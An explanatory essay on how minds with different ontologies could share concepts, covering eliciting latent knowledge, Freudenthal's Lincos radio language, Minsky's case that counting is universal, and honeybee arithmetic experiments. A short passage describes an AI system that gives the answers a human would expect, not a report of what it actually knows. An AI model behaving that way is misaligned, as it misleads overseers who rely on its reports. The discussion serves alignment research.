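# Finding shared concepts with a mind that may divide up the world differently

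## What it takes for two different minds to find common concepts

Two minds can predict the same events equally well and still divide the world into different things. Suppose a person and a machine both watch an open shopping bag. The person sees five apples. The machine tracks the position and speed of every particle in the bag, or the strength of a field at every point in it. It uses these to predict what a camera above the bag will show next, and does so as well as the person. Yet it has no variable for "apple", or even for "object", so it can't simply look up how many objects are in the bag.

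Several fields, including astronomy, face the question of how two such minds could come to share concepts. Zaitsev, in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, distinguishes the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which looks for messages from other civilisations, from messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which composes messages for them. In November 1974, Frank Drake and the staff of the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent a short binary-coded message into space. Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez and colleagues (2024) note in *The Last Arecibo Message* that, half a century later, nobody has detected any sign of an intelligence that might answer.

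The question also applies to artificial intelligence systems, most of which are now neural networks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes these as programs that pass an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simulated neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these neurons until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, but not the concepts the network ends up with.

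### Ontologies, latent variables and anchors

In this field, an ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a mind or model uses to represent the world. A person's ontology might include apples, bags and the relation "inside", while a machine's might include particles and their positions. An ontology mismatch occurs when two minds model the same world with different basic concepts.

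The particle machine is a deliberately simple example. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) say that examples from fundamental physics are useful for thinking about the problem but unlikely to arise in practice. They point out that an AI system's concepts could also be coarser than human ones. For example, it might forecast the course of a society from principles that never mention what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the machine's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all.

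Now close the bag. The person can still feel its weight and see it bulge, and may infer that it holds five apples. The number of apples has become a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a mind uses to explain or predict what it does observe. The machine's particle positions are latent too, since the camera records only light. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, describe the general case with two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who give the same probability to everything they might observe:

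P(X = x | Alice's model) = P(X = x | Bob's model), for every possible observation x.

Alice and Bob can satisfy this equation with completely different latent variables. Alice may explain the observations in terms of apples and Bob in terms of particles, and no failed prediction will show that one of them is wrong.

The difference matters mainly because people mostly care about what lies behind their observations. *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country that the pictures happen not to show. The person ranks that world equally with a peaceful one, though they would much prefer the peaceful one if they knew about the genocide.

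To teach the machine the word "apple", the person needs an anchor, something both sides already know or can observe, from which they can teach or infer further meanings. The camera picture could serve, since both of them predict it. Between stars, an anchor has to be visible from both ends. In *Communicating With Aliens* (2021), the communications engineer Brian McConnell proposes nebulae. He explains that a receiver who gets a picture of a nebula can compare it with the nebula itself and correct the colours and brightness of every later picture. Tastes and emotions can't be checked this way. A sender could attach a symbol for "sweet" to a diagram of a sugar molecule, but a receiver who cannot taste might never connect the two.

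The simplest way to use an anchor is ostension, which gives a word its meaning by showing an instance. A teacher holds up an apple and says "apple", or sends three beeps and then the symbol for three. But any single instance fits many meanings, since the apple is also red, round, edible and held by somebody. Human infants easily learn the right meaning anyway, and from so few examples that Wentworth and Lorell conclude infants must do nearly all the work of picking out candidate meanings before they hear the word. A machine with no notion of an object would start with different candidates. It might take "apple" to mean a certain density of matter, or those particular particles, and misunderstand when the teacher picks up a second apple.

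### Three questions that are easily confused

Whether another mind has a given concept depends partly on how closely one looks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, sort concepts into those that only humans have, those that only machines have and those that both seem to have, and they expect to find differences even in the last group on closer inspection. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, because calling it "sentiment" invites people to assume that the machine's category covers the same cases as their own. Wentworth and Lorell are more hopeful. They think the existing evidence, including the large amount of structure in today's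 networks that people can interpret, shows that concepts converge considerably by default.

Whether two minds share a concept may also depend on the kind of concept. In a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find a distinct representation of electrons inside an advanced AI system, but he is much less confident about finding one for "easy to understand". Electrons are part of the environment that any predictor has to model, whereas how easy something is to understand depends on the mind doing the understanding. A machine with nothing like effort might have no single category for easiness, though Yudkowsky allows that the notion could be general enough to appear anyway.

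A translation can be correct even when one mind lacks the other's concept. The machine watching the bag has no variable for the number of objects, but a rule could take its particle positions, pick out the clumps that hold together when they move, and count them. The translation is a function, N = f(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ), from the machine's variables to the person's. Such a function exists only if the machine's model contains the necessary information. No rule could recover the count from a model that tracked only the bag's total weight, since two small apples may weigh as much as one large one.

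Another obstacle is the length of the translation. Christiano and colleagues consider a machine that thinks in terms of low-level physics and a questioner who wants to know how many people are in a room. The translating function may grow more complicated with each layer that separates the two descriptions (fields, atoms, molecules, rigid bodies). Wentworth suggests that, at the extreme, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system. He does not expect AI systems to be that alien, but he gives about a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky, who does, is basically right. There may also be too many translations. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations of an unknown language could fit all the evidence equally well.

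Finally, even if a good translation exists, somebody still has to find it and know that it is the right one. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a machine's model of the world corresponds to a given human concept. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that make this hard. One is an "unknown substrate", where people do not know what the thing they care about is ultimately made of. The other is an "unknown representation", where they may know exactly what it is but not where to find it in the machine's model.

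Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, with enough computing power to run it. Human science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules. Matching its parts to ordinary life could take perhaps only a few years, because the right match might seem obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any model they might receive, rather than rely on it seeming obvious. This is difficult because people can check a match only on cases where they already know the answer, and they want to use it on the other cases.

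### Six assumptions

Attempts to build a common language, or to argue that one is possible, rely on some or all of the following.

1. Counting is shared. Any mind that can build a transmitter can also count, so numbers can be the first anchor. Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for teaching by radio, begins with elementary mathematics and works up to social life. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) defends the general idea: listeners need not prepare for every conceivable alien, only for those similar enough to humans to build radio or laser transmitters. Palencia-Torres and colleagues, who designed a successor to the 1974 message, allow that another civilisation might understand mathematics differently. And a mind can have numbers without having the same things to number. The machine watching the bag may do arithmetic perfectly and still contain nothing to which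 "five" applies.

2. Physics and chemistry are shared. Hydrogen is the same everywhere, and a civilisation with radio telescopes must know a good deal about electromagnetism. *A geometric framework for interstellar discourse on fundamental physical structures* (2024) describes a recent message design that relies on this, moving from basic mathematics and physics to the biochemistry of life on Earth and then to images. The assumption has to cover more than the facts, because two civilisations could handle the same hydrogen and describe it with different quantities.

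3. Pictures are read alike. A digital image is an array of numbers, and McConnell calculates that a receiver has little to guess in order to rebuild it: the number of bits for each pixel, their order and one dimension of the array. He adds that astronomy depends heavily on photography, so even a species that finds its way by echoes should have learned to handle images. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) is more cautious, since a society of blind extraterrestrials might decode a visual message and get nothing from it. Rebuilding the grid of pixels is in any case only half the task. The receiver must also see that a patch of dark pixels depicts a person.

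4. Every intelligence thinks in objects, causes and goals. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, derives this from limits on memory and time that bind any mind. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of them (2⁵⁰). A mind that did not group features into objects would never meet the same thing twice, and so could never learn from experience. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also gives a voice to an imaginary critic, who asks whether aliens might perceive a "steady flow of formless space in time" instead of separate things. The field-tracking machine comes close to what the critic has in mind.

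5. Both sides want to be understood. Minsky expects conversation with aliens to succeed "provided they are motivated to cooperate". McConnell sees in this the main advantage that an interstellar message would have over animal calls, which no animal designed for a human listener. The researcher Elin McCready, in Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?*, questions a habit that goes with the assumption, that of treating language as a device for conveying facts. People also joke, perform rituals, write fiction and lie.

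6. Correct answers show correct understanding. If the machine gives the right number for every bag on which people test it, they will conclude that it has learned to count objects. But it may have learned to predict what a person looking at the camera picture would say. The two rules give the same answers until one apple hides another, and then the second rule returns four because a person would say four. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to train an AI system to report what it knows, turns on this difference. It can arise between people as well: Minsky asks whether two speakers could attach different meanings to a word and never sense that anything was wrong.

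### An alien and an AI system as partners

An AI system is in some respects a much easier partner than an alien. A signal to Teegarden's Star, the target that Palencia-Torres and colleagues chose, would take about 12.5 years to arrive, and a reply would take as long again. A researcher with access to a neural network can question it thousands of times in an afternoon, changing one word at a time, and record every number inside it as it answers. Futurism reports that scientists at the AI company Anthropic have built tools to trace what happens inside a model during a task, work that Josh Batson of Anthropic likens to biology rather than to mathematics or physics. But having this access doesn't mean understanding the model. A large language model, a network trained on text, can contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and according to TechSpot even the people who build such models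 no longer fully understand how they work. Unlike an alien, these models have learned from human writing and processed the word "apple" in countless sentences, so the two sides start with a great deal in common. This also makes the sixth assumption harder to test, because a network that has absorbed what people write can produce the answer a person would give, whatever concepts it uses for its own predictions. Christiano and colleagues warn that it may become increasingly unclear whether language models' words explain what the models believe or only predict what a human would say. An alien who beams a message at another star presumably hopes that somebody will read it, and can begin with a primer, but a neural network may have no such aim. Training selects it for outputs that score well, which it can produce even if nobody can read its inner workings.

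## Lincos: teaching a language by radio pulses alone

A primer for aliens has to teach a language using only that language. Hans Freudenthal (1905–1990), of Utrecht University, tried to write one in his book *Lincos: Design of a Language for Cosmic Intercourse* (1960). The name is short for the Latin *lingua cosmica*. His pupils receive only radio signals, so they can't see pictures or ask questions. Joseph Blum wrote in his *Book Review* for the US National Security Agency that this makes the first few lessons crucial, because a pupil who misses them will understand nothing that follows.

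Freudenthal hoped that Lincos could eventually convey everything humans know. The volume he published covers mathematics, time, human behaviour, space, motion and mass. He planned a second volume on matter, the Earth, life and more behaviour, but it never appeared.

The wish for a universal language is much older than Lincos. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (2026) traces it to 17th-century English scholars who wanted every word to contain its own definition. In John Wilkins's language, published in 1668, the word for a cat is *Zipi*: *Zi* for beasts, *p* for the fourth kind of beast (rapacious and catlike) and *i* for the fourth species of that kind. Anyone who learns the word also learns Wilkins's classification, which puts bears with the cats and armadillos with the dogs. Freudenthal instead based Lincos on the logical notation of the Italian mathematician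 Giuseppe Peano, which needs no such classification.

### What pulses can show

The course opens with lines like these, in which each dot is a short pulse:

· · · · · > · · ·

· · · < · · · · ·

· · · · = · · · ·

The five pulses represent their number by showing it, and Freudenthal called such signals "ideophonetic" words. The sign printed here as ">" is an arbitrary radio signal, and the pupil has to work out from many examples that it means "greater than".

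This is easy to get wrong, as Freudenthal shows in *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980; first published in 1958). Suppose the teacher sends four pulses, an unknown signal POF, two pulses, an unknown signal RIK and then six pulses. The obvious reading is 4 + 2 = 6, but POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", in which case the line would mean that 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. More sums of the same form would not help, because a + b = c and a = c − b are true of exactly the same numbers.

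Freudenthal's remedy is to introduce one unknown word at a time, beginning with lines such as 4 RIK 4. The pupil still has to reason about what the teacher would send. That line is also true if RIK means "divides", and the pupil can rule this out only because a teacher who meant "divides" would surely have sent 2 RIK 4 as well.

Next come compact numerals. Freudenthal uses binary notation, since other beings may not have ten fingers:

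· = 1, · · = 10, · · · = 11, · · · · = 100

The variable follows. Bruno Bassi, in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992), gives the lines in decimal notation. The first is 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, and the next two put 13 and then 1 in place of the 3 on both sides. After more lines of this kind, an unknown sign appears where the changing number stood:

4 + a > 2 + a

The pupil should conclude that "a" stands for any number. But the last line would also make sense if "a" were a new name for one particular number. The pupil can rule that out only later, when the same letter has to equal 5 in one equation and something else in the next.

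Freudenthal names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing some numbers that belong to it and some that don't. He introduces the word for "set" after the pupil has met several sets. Then he turns an equation into a question by putting a new sign in front of it. "?x x + 2 = 7" means "which x makes x + 2 equal 7?", and the pupil learns this from the solution that follows, x = 5. But Latronico (2008) points out in *Communication Against Logical Form* that "10 + 1" is a true reply to "?x x = 10 + 1". Freudenthal wants "11", but at this stage he has no word for rejecting "10 + 1", so he can only send good answers and hope that the pupil notices what they have in common.

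Durations, like numbers, can be shown directly. The teacher sends a dash that lasts three seconds, between two new words and a number:

Dur —— = Sec 3

Over many such lines the number stays proportional to the length of the dash, whatever its wavelength, so the pupil can infer that *Dur* means duration and *Sec* is a unit of time. Freudenthal then starts a clock that ticks in the background for the rest of the course. He sends a noise, then a line containing its start and end times on the clock, the new word *Fit* ("happens") and a copy of the noise. From then on he can refer to any past event by its time. Blum found it highly plausible that a humanlike pupil who knew our kind of mathematics could learn the first chapter, but expected naming events to be harder.

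### What Freudenthal has to stage

A radio signal can show a number or a duration directly, by containing five pulses or lasting three seconds, but it can't show a promise or a wish this way. Freudenthal therefore writes dialogues for the chapter on behaviour. His characters, whom Bassi calls Ha and Hb, can only talk, and they talk about mathematics because the pupil knows no other subject. "Ha *Inq* Hb ?x 2x = 5" means that Ha asks Hb which number, doubled, makes 5. Hb replies 5/2, and Ha says *Ben*, "good".

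Here the course moves from showing examples to acting out scenes. Five pulses are an actual example of five, whoever sends them, but the conversations between Ha and Hb never took place. A single transmitter sends both sides, and the pupil has to treat its signals as speech between two characters, as a theatre audience would.

*Ben* and its opposite *Mal*, "bad", need careful handling, because the pupil already has words for "true" and "false". If Ha praised every true answer and rejected every false one, *Ben* might simply be another word for "true". So Freudenthal has Ha ask for the x that makes 4x equal 10, and Hb needs three attempts:

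| Hb's answer | Is it true? | Ha's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10/4 | Yes | *Mal* |
| 1/2 | No | *Mal* |
| 5/2 | Yes | *Ben* |

(The second answer is 1/2 in Blum's review and 1/4 in Bassi's paper; both are false.) The first row shows the difference between the two ideas. Ten quarters is the right number, but Ha rejects it because Hb has not reduced the fraction.

The table still leaves several meanings open. *Ben* could mean "true and in lowest terms", or "the answer I had in mind". Another dialogue, which Latronico reproduces, rules out the first. Ha asks how much 100 + 1 is, and Hb replies "100 + 1". Ha says that the reply is true but that giving it was *Mal*, and approves when Hb says "101". The pupil can now see that *Mal* describes the act of making a statement, which can be bad even when the statement is true. Later examples extend *Mal* to unclear answers and to remarks nobody asked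 for.

Latronico argues that a false answer, an unfinished sum and an interruption each break a rule of conversation of the kind the philosopher Paul Grice later described, such as to be truthful, concise and relevant. A pupil who already follows such rules will see this pattern, but any other pupil will see only a list of unrelated offences. Even the first pupil learns only what makes a reply good, because nothing in a conversation about arithmetic shows that humans also use "good" for a person who feeds a stranger.

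Latronico's most detailed example is the verb "to perceive". The pupil first learns *Sci*, "to know", from scenes in which one actor tells another the answer to a question. The natural rule to draw from them is:

if Hb knows something, then somebody has told Hb.

Then a noise occurs, and Hb knows about it although nobody has told him. Asked why, he says that he *Ani* it. A computer that held to the rule would reject this as a contradiction. The pupil is supposed to reason that the teacher is competent, wouldn't contradict himself for no purpose and must therefore be introducing a new idea. So the pupil revises the rule:

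if Hb knows something, then somebody has told Hb, or Hb has perceived it.

*Ani* could still mean "caused" rather than "perceived", since whoever made a noise also knows about it without being told. A later scene does not rule this out, because the event happened too long ago for the actor to have either perceived or caused it. Only the chapter on space rules out "caused", by showing two actors who perceive the same event at different times. A later lesson can therefore resolve an ambiguity left by an earlier one, provided that the pupil keeps the alternatives in mind.

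Lincos offers no such test for other words. Freudenthal introduces an actor, Ba, who observes events and makes unintelligible sounds but cannot speak or count, and then states that Ba is an "animal" and the others are "human". A human baby also fits this description, and the pupil has just received a chart of the ages at which humans learn to speak and count. Unless the text also gives Ba's age, the pupil may take "animal" to mean "infant". The word "polite" is even harder to convey. An actor may state what he wants another to do, but first asking permission to make the request is more polite, and a pupil whose own society has no such custom may see only a longer sentence.

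The chapter on space again gives the pupil something to check. Freudenthal introduces distance through delay. The longer a message from Ha takes to reach Hb, the farther apart they are. Latronico objects that the delays describe only an ordering of positions, which a pupil will recognise as space only if they already have the concept. But Freudenthal then gives the speed of light and the wavelengths that hydrogen emits. A pupil who has misunderstood the unit of length will get one length from the speed of light and a different one from the wavelengths. This check makes "metre" a safer word than "polite", although it comes later in the course.

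In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Freudenthal (1970) doubted that even a constant of nature would be recognisable on its own, since another civilisation might define it with an extra factor of 2π. He preferred to describe the hydrogen spectrum, where the context would make the number's meaning clear.

### What the receiver must already share

Freudenthal assumed that the receiver of Lincos was human or humanlike in its mental life, though not in its body. He never claimed that the language would work for every possible mind. Bassi and others have spelled out what this mental likeness includes.

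The receiver needs an intuitive arithmetic similar to ours, which Minsky later argued any intelligence would develop. It must also interpret a pause as a separator and a longer pause as a stronger one, because Lincos uses pauses as brackets to distinguish (2 + 3) × 4 from 2 + (3 × 4). Freudenthal thought that pauses explained themselves. The linguist Esa Itkonen (2000), in a post titled *extraterrestrial*, compares them to the pulses that stand for numbers, because signals separated by less silence are also more closely related in meaning.

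The receiver must also be familiar with dialogue. In *The Search for the Perfect Language* (excerpted on the website Samizdat), Umberto Eco imagines angels who read one another's thoughts or see all truths directly in the mind of God. They might be excellent mathematicians, but the rules of question and answer would make no sense to them.

Finally, the receiver has to treat the broadcast as a lesson. Examples of "=" with the numbers one to five do not logically justify writing 6 = 6. Latronico argues that the receiver takes this step by asking what the sender meant, and so must assume that there is a sender who means something. Eco adds that the receiver must expect a rule that has held so far to keep holding.

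How could anyone tell whether a pupil had understood? Lederberg raised a version of this question in a letter of March 1970, asking what would prove an interpretation of a lost language such as Etruscan correct without a dictionary. He thought that little more than internal inconsistency was left as a test. Freudenthal replied that Etruscan texts deal with an unfamiliar religion, whereas he had designed Lincos to be understood. He had often given people at conferences Lincos texts to decipher, and by his account it always worked, though he admitted that this was not a well-controlled experiment. His readers were also humans who had spent years with questions and answers at school, so their success is little evidence about the assumptions that matter most. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009) describes a later blind test of a comparable message.

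### Formal precision against communication

Freudenthal presented Lincos as a step towards Leibniz's *characteristica universalis*, a language of exact symbols in which scholars could settle disputes by calculation. Bassi finds that Lincos resembles such a language less as the course goes on. Its grammar has no general rules, and the pupil learns how each new word behaves from examples. The question sign works for "which x?", but questions with "why" and "whether" have the same form as statements. Freudenthal deliberately kept some ambiguities, including that of "why", because he thought they were deeply rooted in human behaviour.

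Bassi concludes that formal precision and communication conflict. In a fully formal language, rules determine which strings of symbols make sense, regardless of what a speaker has in mind. Freudenthal deliberately gave this up because he wanted people to be able to say anything in Lincos, including nonsense, and he relied on speakers to know what they were saying. In 1974 he wrote that the right degree of formalisation depends on what one has to communicate, and that one can choose full formalisation only if one has nothing to communicate. Bassi accepts this, but asks how a language fitted to one problem of communication could be a step towards a universal one.

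Latronico grants that numbers and durations are real anchors but questions whether Freudenthal builds the later concepts out of them. His clearest example is "set". To define a word, Freudenthal normally shows something it does not apply to. But in the mathematics he uses, numbers are sets, so he has no ordinary example of a non-set and instead states that the logical connective "and" is not a set. Only a receiver who already had the concept could guess what this statement was for. Latronico thinks the same holds for good and bad, perception and space, and calls the result "a mere vocabulary", a list of names for things the receiver already knows.

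That seems too strong for parts of the course. Bassi holds that a receiver could learn much mathematics, and even some rules of behaviour, from Lincos itself. A pupil who had never thought about prime numbers could form the concept from multiplication and a list of examples. The same pupil could learn one of the games Ha and Hb play, in which they take turns choosing a number from one to ten, and whoever pushes the total past a hundred wins. Both are new combinations of ideas the pupil already has. Latronico's argument does apply to concepts that can't be formed by combining existing ideas. For those, Lincos can at best attach a word to something both minds already have.

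### Brouwer's influence

This limit would not have surprised Freudenthal's mentor, L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism. Brouwer held that mathematics is a mental construction that needs no language. Speech can prompt a listener to build something similar, but nothing guarantees that the two constructions match. He also thought that numbers come from the experience of time. When one sensation gives way to another and the mind retains the first, the idea of two arises, and repeating the process produces the other numbers.

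Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) argues that intuitionism is the unstated premise of Lincos, because Freudenthal chose to show only numbers and durations directly, out of everything he wanted to teach, and these are the foundations of Brouwer's mathematics. The essay notes that Freudenthal helped to edit Brouwer's collected works and acknowledged Brouwer's influence on his ideas about teaching. But the evidence is circumstantial, since the 1960 book discusses Bertrand Russell and Quine and never mentions Brouwer. The essay also considers and rejects a simpler explanation, that a radio signal can show little besides the number and length of its pulses. A signal can also show its own wavelength, and Freudenthal taught the words for wavelength and frequency in the same way as duration, though neither has any special place in intuitionism.

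The choice meant that Freudenthal had to teach a language to pupils who already knew the mathematics, the reverse of a schoolteacher's task. Lentink (2025), in *The Cosmic Language*, argues that Freudenthal's book was as much about mathematics education and the philosophy of language as about aliens. Brouwer had written in 1905 that language can accompany only an understanding that already exists, which is close to Latronico's conclusion a century later.

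### From conversations to programs

CosmicOS (2014), a more recent project, starts like Freudenthal's Lincos but then teaches the receiver to run programs. Its author admired how Lincos conveys fuzzy ideas through talk about mathematics, and wondered what talk about programs could convey. According to CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, the message moves from mathematics and logic to programs, and then uses simulations and a kind of theatre to show behaviour. A draft is 303,242 symbols long and uses an alphabet of four.

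Receivers can check their reading of a program by running it, which they can't do with Ha and Hb's conversations. If they misread an instruction, the program will often stop or produce garbage, whereas they may misread *Inq* for a hundred lines without noticing. But running a program tests only whether they understand how it works. If it simulates two figures that meet and exchange something, receivers can run it flawlessly and still not know whether it shows a gift, a sale or a theft.

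## Counting as common ground: Minsky's argument and the bee experiments

Freudenthal assumed that anyone who received Lincos would have an arithmetic like ours. Minsky tried to explain why they would. He considers aliens that have evolved and can solve hard problems, such as how to build a spaceship. He expects them to think in ways that humans can follow, though he calls his arguments for this "very weak".

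As part of his case, Minsky argues that limited resources push every mind towards symbols for objects, causes and goals. He calls this economics. A mind that divides the world into separate things can work on one part of a problem at a time and reuse the same mental machinery for each. A mind with goals can decide what to spend its time on.

Minsky adds a principle he calls sparseness, which holds that for some very simple ideas, anything similar is either the same idea or a vastly more complicated one. A mind that evolves by trying simple ideas before complicated ones should find these ideas wherever it lives. Minsky suspects that objects, causes and goals are ideas of this kind, but arithmetic is the only example he works out.

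### A search through the simplest machines

His evidence comes partly from a search that he made with his student Daniel Bobrow. They looked at Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time and a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to one internal state of the machine and one symbol under the head, and fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Here is a complete machine with a single state:

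- If the square contains a 1, leave it and move right.
- If the square is blank, write a 1 and move right.

If this machine starts at the left end of the row 111, it moves to the right end and then lengthens the row by one at every step, forever.

Minsky and Bobrow worked through the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a row of symbols by one, as the machine above does. Minsky calls these A-machines and regards them as the beginnings of arithmetic. A "B-machine" that counted in a similar but not identical way would be so much more complicated that a brain would probably find many A-machines first.

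A few thousand machines is a small sample. In one common way of writing them, with two symbols and a separate halting state, there are 64 machines with one working state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. On this count, the search would have ended among the two-state machines. These have very little memory, and lengthening a row is one of the few lasting changes they can make to a tape.

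The result also depends on what kind of machine one lists. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram describes searches through other simple programs, including cellular automata. The simplest of these are rows of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules. Under rule 252, a cell becomes black if it or its left neighbour was black, so a black block grows by one cell at every step, which is a form of counting. But the same short list contains rule 30, whose output is irregular enough to serve as a source of random numbers. Wolfram says even fairly basic facts about rule 30 are still not understood. So counting also appears among these machines, but it is no longer the only interesting thing they do.

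There is a more general reason for caution. Mathematicians often measure how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are these lengths in two programming languages, then

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that translates the second language into the first. It is the same for every x, so it hardly matters when programs are long. But it can easily exceed the length of the shortest programs, and then the two languages may disagree completely about which ideas are simplest. Minsky's argument is about the shortest programs. An alien brain built on different principles might come across its simple ideas in a different order.

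### Arithmetic without the number 4

Minsky's other evidence is that arithmetic seems impossible to alter slightly. Suppose we try to leave out the number 4, so that the numbers run 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 is even, and so are 7 and 9, because each is two more than the last. And 5 + 5 is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2, which is 9. So "5" behaves exactly as 4 used to, and "9" as 8 did, which means we have only renamed the numbers.

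Minsky also tries to make two numbers equal, say 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 becomes 3 instead of 9, and a sum can be smaller than either of the numbers added. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things. They are useless for counting sheep, but people keep track of the days of the week with a system in which 7 equals 0. A machine stuck in a six-step loop, of the kind he and Bobrow set aside, in effect counts in the system where 6 equals 0. So there are simple systems similar to ordinary arithmetic, and a creature that cared mostly about cycles might discover them first.

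A mind that has found an A-machine does not yet have the rest of arithmetic. Adding requires lengthening a row a chosen number of times and then stopping, multiplying requires repeating the addition, and thinking about prime numbers requires a general idea of whole number. In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Louis Narens accepts that an advanced technology requires sums with particular numbers but doubts that it requires this general idea.

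His example is a formal system that contains the real numbers (all the points on a continuous line), addition, multiplication, "less than", 0 and 1. It can express any particular sum. For instance, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes

(1 + 1) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

But no formula in the system is true of all and only the whole numbers. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that the system's axioms decide every one of its statements. If a formula could pick out the whole numbers, the system would contain enough arithmetic for Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, and some statements would be undecided. A mind that worked like this could do an engineer's calculations without ever forming the concept of a prime number.

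Humans get the general idea of number by noticing the pattern in 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Narens traces this to our ability to reflect on the grammar of languages, which other species may lack. He would therefore be wary of using primes in a message, and has more confidence in geometry. Any species that builds equipment has to move rigid objects, and movement alone can define a sphere, so the receiver doesn't need to see anything. If one point of an object stays still while the object turns in every possible way, any other point traces out a sphere. Narens's example refutes the claim that anyone who can calculate must have the general idea of number. But he has shown only that a mind without it is possible, and such a mind may never have evolved anywhere.

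### From numbers to causes and goals

Minsky bases his case for objects, causes and goals on the economics principle and on examples from human thought, with no search like the one through Turing machines. English speakers say "it will rain" although no "it" makes the rain. He takes this as a sign that the mind is built to look for causes, but English grammar can at most show how humans think.

He also pointed to the General Problem Solver, a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. Such a system replaces a hard problem with easier ones. Minsky saw no way to prove that every intelligence must work like this, but he knew of no comparably powerful idea. Since then, neural networks have learned to solve many hard problems without anyone programming such a scheme into them. They may develop something similar during training, and comparing separately trained networks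 is one way to look for concepts that recur.

Minsky also uses sparseness to argue that two people are unlikely to attach different meanings to a word, such as "green", and never notice. One meaning would probably be vastly more complicated than the other, he reasons, and both people would have learned the simpler one. "Sparseness means we can trust one another," he writes. He expects the principle to support even the scenes from social life in Lincos.

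Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, since complicated ideas can vary in all kinds of ways. People also can't tell by introspection which of their ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy to us but might astonish an alien. And his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He concedes that it may be impossible to communicate with minds that have gone far beyond this, but he hopes they would still keep account of the time and space they use, which could serve as a kind of universal currency.

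### Teaching bees to add one

By Minsky's standards, building a honeycomb doesn't make a bee intelligent, because the ability evolved and the bee didn't have to work it out. But he thought it would make sense to try to speak to an animal that learns to solve new, hard problems. Scarlett Howard, Adrian Dyer, Andrew Greentree and colleagues have spent years giving honeybees new problems to solve. In a paper in the journal Leonardo, they treat bees as a stand-in for aliens. Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life* summarises their argument that if two species as different as humans and bees can both do mathematics, mathematics might form the basis of a universal language.

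*Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment, which used 14 bees. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze, saw a card with coloured shapes on it, and then chose between two more cards. The correct card had one more shape than the first if the shapes were blue, and one fewer if they were yellow. Bees got sugar water for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. Over 100 choices, their success rate rose from chance (50%) to about 80%.

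The first card never had three shapes on it during training. In the tests it always did, the shapes were of a new kind and there was no reward. Each bee made ten choices in each test:

| Task | Right card | Wrong card | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
| 3 − 1 | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| 3 − 1 | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

The bees did better than chance in all four tests. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019) explains how the team ruled out simpler strategies. A bee that always chose the larger number after blue would fail the first test, and one that always chose the card most like the first would have failed often in training. But a bee could pass all four tests with a combination of cruder rules, choosing the number nearest to three and, when both were equally near,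 the larger after blue and the smaller after yellow. This would have failed in training whenever the wrong card had the same number of shapes as the first card, but the bees did make mistakes in training, so the combination is harder to exclude. The team claims only that bees can add and subtract one, and leaves open whether they could manage larger sums.

In another experiment, ten bees learned to fly to the card with more shapes, and ten others learned to fly to the card with fewer. Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals* reports that when the researchers then offered a blank card and a card with one shape, the bees trained on "fewer" chose the blank one 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that bees place zero below one. Clint Perry, who studies bee cognition at Queen Mary University of London, told Smithsonian Magazine that the bees might only have been tracking how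 often each kind of card had brought a reward.

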